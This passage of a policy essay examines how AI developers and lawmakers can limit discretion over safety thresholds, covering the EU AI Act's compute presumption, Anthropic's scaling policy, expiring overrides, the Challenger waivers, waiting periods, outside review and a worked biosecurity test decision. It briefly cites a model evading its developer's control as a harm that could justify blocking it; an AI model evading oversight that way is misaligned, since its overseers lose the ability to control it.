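Applying a looser rule only to later models is one way to limit a developer's discretion. Other arrangements combine a fixed trigger with some room for judgment. The trigger lets outsiders see when the developer has to act, and limits set beforehand keep the room for judgment from making the rule meaningless.

### A presumption that the developer can rebut

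The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer then has extra duties, such as assessing and reducing the risk. But as Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, and the Commission decides whether to accept the rebuttal.

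A presumption determines the decision when the evidence is unclear. The developer has most of the evidence, and having to rebut the presumption gives it a reason to produce that evidence. Anthropic's 2025 policy put the burden of proof on the company in much the same way, but Anthropic itself decided whether it had met that burden.

The presumption fails when the trigger misses dangerous models. A developer can train a small model to imitate a large one and get much of the large model's ability for a fraction of the computation. Newer reasoning models also do much of their computing when they answer a question, and a threshold based on training doesn't count that computing. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, but then it has to justify the designation itself.

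The compute threshold can also cover too many models. California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Maldonado cites a projection by Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed that higher threshold by 2027, and over 200 by 2030. If most of their developers file rebuttals, officials will have little time for each one. It helps that the Commission can change its threshold without a new statute, whereas California's law only requires an annual reassessment.

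Another weakness is that the rebuttal compares a model with the best ones available. A model that was at the frontier last year may be well behind it now, so its developer could argue that the presumption should no longer apply, even though the model would be just as useful to an attacker as before.

### Discretion that can only add safeguards

A developer can also let people depart from a rule in only one direction. If the imaginary developer's model reaches the cut-off, it gets the stronger safeguards whatever the panel thinks. If the model falls short, the panel may still require them.

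Suppose, as before, that a test flags 80 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones, and that a missed danger is 49 times as bad as needless safeguards. The panel is less accurate than the test, recognizing 60 percent of dangerous models and wrongly objecting to 15 percent of safe ones. Its mistakes are independent of the test's. The table shows the expected loss for 1,000 models.

| Chance of danger before testing | Test alone | Panel can only add safeguards | Panel alone |
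|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 197 | 272 | 345 |
| 5% | 585 | 419 | 1,123 |
| 20% | 2,040 | 972 | 4,040 |

This panel should not decide alone, but if it can only add safeguards, it improves on the test when the prior probability that a model is dangerous is 5 or 20 percent, because it catches some of the dangerous models that the test missed. At 1 percent it does more harm than good, since nearly all the models it stops are safe. One-way discretion therefore suits new and much larger models better than modest updates. It also limits the damage from the kind of bad overrides that researchers have found among managers and judges, because a bad override can only add unnecessary safeguards.

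Anthropic gave itself this kind of freedom in April 2026 by adding to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that it may pause even where its commitments don't require it. But permission to be stricter has no effect if the people who hold it are eager to release a model. One-way discretion can also weaken the rule, because a developer that knows it can never waive a cut-off may set a lenient one. And if the test is badly wrong, harmless models keep their safeguards indefinitely. A developer that wants strict cut-offs probably needs some way to make exceptions.

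### Overrides with reasons and an expiry date

Exceptions are safest when they are visible and temporary. The people who override the rule record what it required, what evidence justifies departing from it, and who agreed. They also set an expiry date, after which the rule applies again unless someone makes a new case. Without that date, the exception lasts until someone acts to restore the rule, and usually nobody has a strong reason to do so.

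Anthropic already does some of this. When it describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep to the description or track and report noteworthy departures. In each report, it must also explain any internal deployments of covered models since the previous one, and whether those decisions still look reasonable. But departures from a described safeguard have no expiry date, and because the reports come out months apart, the public may learn of a departure long after it began.

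A written record makes it easier to tell a justified exception from a convenient one, and to check later whether the reasons held up. It can't by itself stop people from granting the same exception repeatedly.

### The waivers before Challenger

NASA had formal waivers and still lost a space shuttle. Each shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters built in segments, and rubber rings sealed the joints against hot gas. After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that gas had burned through the main ring in one joint and damaged the backup. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, responded by imposing a launch constraint, which formally barred flights until someone resolved the problem or waived the constraint.

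Mulloy then waived the constraint for each of the next six flights, and again for Challenger. On January 28, 1986, a seal in a different joint of one booster failed in cold weather, and all seven people on board died.

Mulloy told the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, that a constraint meant reviewing whether the previous flight had changed the reasons for thinking it was safe to fly. The constraint should have stopped launches until NASA had fixed the seals, but in practice NASA would launch unless something new turned up. On the night before the accident, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against launching in the cold. Some later testified that they had felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe.

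The six safe returns were weak evidence. By the same calculation as for the 20 model releases, six flights without a disaster rule out only a risk above about 39 percent per flight (with 95 percent confidence). Several shuttles also came back with more seal damage, which should have counted against the next waiver.

The Rogers Commission found that the senior officials who approved the launch did not know about the constraint or the six waivers. One manager could impose the constraint and repeatedly waive it without anyone more senior having to know.

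An AI developer could guard against this by requiring new evidence and a more senior signature for each renewal, and by limiting the number of renewals. It needs such limits even more than NASA did, because NASA's engineers could recover the boosters and see the burned rings, while a developer that waives a safeguard may get no physical sign that it came close to a disaster.

### Waiting periods

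A waiting period gives people time to find problems without anyone first having to decide how dangerous a model is. In November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to make future models more capable. In a passage quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), Amodei argues that even this short delay prevents the tightest loop, in which a new model immediately starts to improve the next one. The delay also gives people about as much time to study the model as METR had for its tests of Mythos 5.1.

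Amodei wants the law to require a longer minimum wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, that companies couldn't negotiate down. A qualified agency would have discretion to extend it substantially.

The wait would slow progress less than its length might suggest, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's own estimates, which Lifland (2026) gives in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, concern nearer milestones:

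| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and they assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland thinks the 14-day version is worth having, partly as practice. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds it almost absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving toward a canyon in thick fog, and Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. They disagree mostly about the purpose of the wait. Two weeks is useful for inspecting each model before it helps to build the next, but does very little to give society time to prepare.

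Anthropic still has to decide which models advance the frontier, when their training ended, and which research counts as improving capabilities. If it upgraded a model in many small steps, it could argue that no single step was large enough to trigger the wait. The wait is also an experiment outside the RSP, although Amodei hopes to formalize such measures over time.

Developers could also require a waiting period before changes that loosen their rules take effect. A 60-day wait would have prevented Anthropic's amendment about insiders from applying to Claude Opus 4.

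### Who has to sign

The strength of each of these limits depends on who can lift it. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which normally learn of a decision only afterward. At OpenAI, the chief executive also makes the ordinary decisions, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group, but the board can reverse them.

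Anthropic's board and the trust must approve a Risk Report in advance only if it relies heavily on the comparison with competitors. Requiring approval in this case is sensible, since "others are just as dangerous" is an easy argument to abuse. But the company's executives write the report, so they have a lot of influence over whether it seems to rely heavily on the comparison. If they conclude that the risk is low in absolute terms, they don't need the approval.

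Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer holds several roles that a more cautious design would separate. The officer interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, approves decisions under it and receives reports that the company has violated it. Staff can also report violations to an executive outside the officer's team, and a complaint about the officer can go to a board member. The board gets an update on all such reports every quarter. These measures help protect against breaches of the policy, but they do less to protect against a generous interpretation of it.

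Most other developers have fewer such checks. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear from the frameworks who makes the final decision or can veto it. Anthropic scored 75 percent for having an executive in charge of risk, three other companies scored 25 percent, and the median was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The study graded documents, so some companies may have better procedures than they describe, but outsiders can't hold them to procedures they haven't published.

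### When Anthropic must bring in a reviewer

Anthropic must get at least one full outside review when a Risk Report meets two conditions:

- The report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research.
- The public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right.

The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each decide that a report meets the redaction condition. At least 200 employees see the full text and can object if they think the public version hides too much. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand a review of any Risk Report, whether or not it meets the two conditions.

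The condition about capability is hard to apply. Anthropic's November determination was about its rate of progress and future models, and Zinner notes that the company did not consider its newest model to have met the threshold. Under a literal reading of the policy, the company could therefore be past the threshold while none of its models is "highly capable", and no review would be mandatory. That would be a strange result, and Anthropic's separate plans for this threshold do include outside review. But the company should settle which reading applies before its next Risk Report, while nobody yet knows which one would be convenient.

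Anthropic chooses the reviewer after consulting the board, and the trust must approve the choice. The reviewer needs experience with dangerous-capability evaluations, including how they can mislead, and can't have a financial interest in the company. The people doing the review can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic also wants reviewers whose income and reputation don't depend entirely on further work for AI companies, which rules out some of the most obvious candidates.

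The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and has 30 days to comment. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved the report. The reviewer can point out a weak argument but can't block a decision. Anthropic says it may later require the review to come before the board's.

### What redactions can hide

The company can redact the public version for legal reasons or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy. It must disclose that each redaction exists and try to give a brief reason. The reviewer sees almost everything and comments on whether the redactions are fair, but can't reveal the redacted material.

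In late 2026, METR worked on Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But the power to veto makes published reviews hard to interpret, because outsiders might never hear of an unfavorable review that the company blocked.

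For its November assessment of automated research, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material, so readers could at least tell how much they had to take on trust.

A committee of the British Parliament wanted to see the redacted evidence. On December 4, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, refused to give it the unredacted report because the redacted information could help other developers move faster. White accepted in the letter that withholding this information makes METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11.

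The grounds White gave do not easily justify refusing Byrne's request. Publishing the evidence would inform every competitor, but showing it in confidence to a few legislators would not, unless one of them leaked it. A company that wants people to rely on outside review should expect someone other than its chosen reviewer to check it occasionally.

### Putting the lines into law

Anthropic now argues that voluntary rules are not enough, and it wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone "is no longer sufficient". Its June 2026 framework for legislation would require a risk report at least every six months and an independent evaluator for each large developer, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from seeking out a lenient one. That is stricter than the RSP,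 under which Anthropic picks its own reviewer with the trust's approval.

A draft bill by Anthropic leaked in October. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if the model could cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. To block the model, the department would then have to convince a federal judge in Washington. No other agency could suspend the model.

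The bill's thresholds are far lower than OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But they set only how severe the harm must be. Almost any capable model could contribute to 50 deaths if a one-in-a-billion chance counts, so the judge would have to decide how likely the harm must be. The bill therefore contains a standard, even though it looks like a bright-line rule. The judge would at least decide before an accident, unlike Cardozo's jury.

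In his November essay, Amodei no longer gave numbers and proposed a broader government power to stop releases, training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. He also proposed blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

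| Line | Trigger | Consequence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations in training | Extra duties unless the developer rebuts the presumption | European Commission |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Could cause $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Government can block the model | Federal judge |
| Amodei's blocking power | Unacceptable risk to the public | Government can block release, training or internal use | Government, through a defined administrative process |
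| Amodei's waiting period | Significantly more capable frontier model | No use in capabilities research for 60 to 90 days | Fixed minimum, which an agency can extend |

Amodei wants a defined process so that officials don't make arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power to block models but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgment calls, because these risks are so hard to measure. He prefers limits on the computation that companies use for AI research, which would require measuring an input rather than judging danger. An inspector could check such a limit more easily, but like the EU line, it would weaken as methods become more efficient.

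A federal law could also replace stricter state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the leaked draft would override so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than nothing. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly be a floor, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed on both points. Liability gives a company a reason to go beyond the legal minimum, which matters most when the minimum is out of date.

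### A worked decision

Suppose the imaginary developer combines several of these limits. It has trained a new model and tested whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The model must score below the cut-off to pass a test.

| Test | Cut-off | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding mistakes in 100 laboratory protocols | 50 found | 62 | Failed |
| Planning trial with novices | Uplift of 2 | 1.4 | Passed |
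| Designing DNA that evades screening | One workable design | None | Passed |
| 200 troubleshooting questions | 149 correct | 196 | Saturated |

The developer's two previous models scored 193 and 195 on the troubleshooting questions, so that test is no longer very informative about any of them. The framework doesn't count a saturated test as a pass and requires the developer to replace it before testing another model.

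If a model fails one test, it is presumed to have reached the threshold and so to need the stronger safeguards. These are ready, so the developer can release the model with them immediately. The remaining question is whether the developer may remove them.

The developer's staff and outside experts wrote down their priors before the tests, and most were close to 5 percent. Suppose each unsaturated test flags 80 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. If the tests' errors are independent, one failure and two passes leave a 2.04 percent chance that the model is dangerous, just above the 2 percent line from the earlier example. If the two passed tests share blind spots and should count as one, the chance is 8.6 percent. The developer can't show that the errors are independent, so it has no good reason to depart from the default.

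The framework lists in advance two kinds of evidence that can rebut the presumption. One is proof of a specific fault in the test, followed by a new test without that fault. The other is a laboratory trial in which the model gives novices no significant help. Staff impressions, a competitor's release and the cost of the safeguards don't count.

The developer finds that 40 of the 100 protocols closely match exercises on public websites. The model found the mistake in all 40 of those, but in only 22 of the other 60. This overlap is a real broken leg, because anyone with the data can check it and it explains the score. An outside group writes 100 new protocols and keeps the cut-off at 50, and the model finds the mistake in 36 of them.

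It has now passed three valid tests. Even if the three count as one because they share the same blind spots, a prior of 5 percent falls to 1.2 percent, which is below the line. Someone whose prior was above 8.4 percent would still have reason to object.

The framework allows only one retest. A dangerous model has a 20 percent chance of passing any one test by mistake, so it would have a 49 percent chance of passing at least one of three independent retests.

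The officer in charge of the framework and the chief executive must both agree to lift the safeguards. The outside group must confirm the fault and the new result, and the board must approve because the override weakens the protections. If any of them refuses, the safeguards stay. The board receives the file at least 14 days before the change takes effect.

The override expires after 90 days, or sooner if the developer upgrades the model or someone finds a better way to draw out its abilities. The developer can renew it once, and only with a new result from the test that replaces the saturated one.

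The developer publishes a record of the override that includes all the scores and cut-offs (among them the original 62), the priors, the reasons for the override, who approved it, any dissent and the expiry date. It withholds the protocols and the novices' plans, which could help an attacker, but the outside group has seen them and states publicly whether they weaken the conclusion. If the new score had been 55, the developer would have had to publish that too, because outsiders can't judge how well it handles exceptions if they see only the ones it granted.
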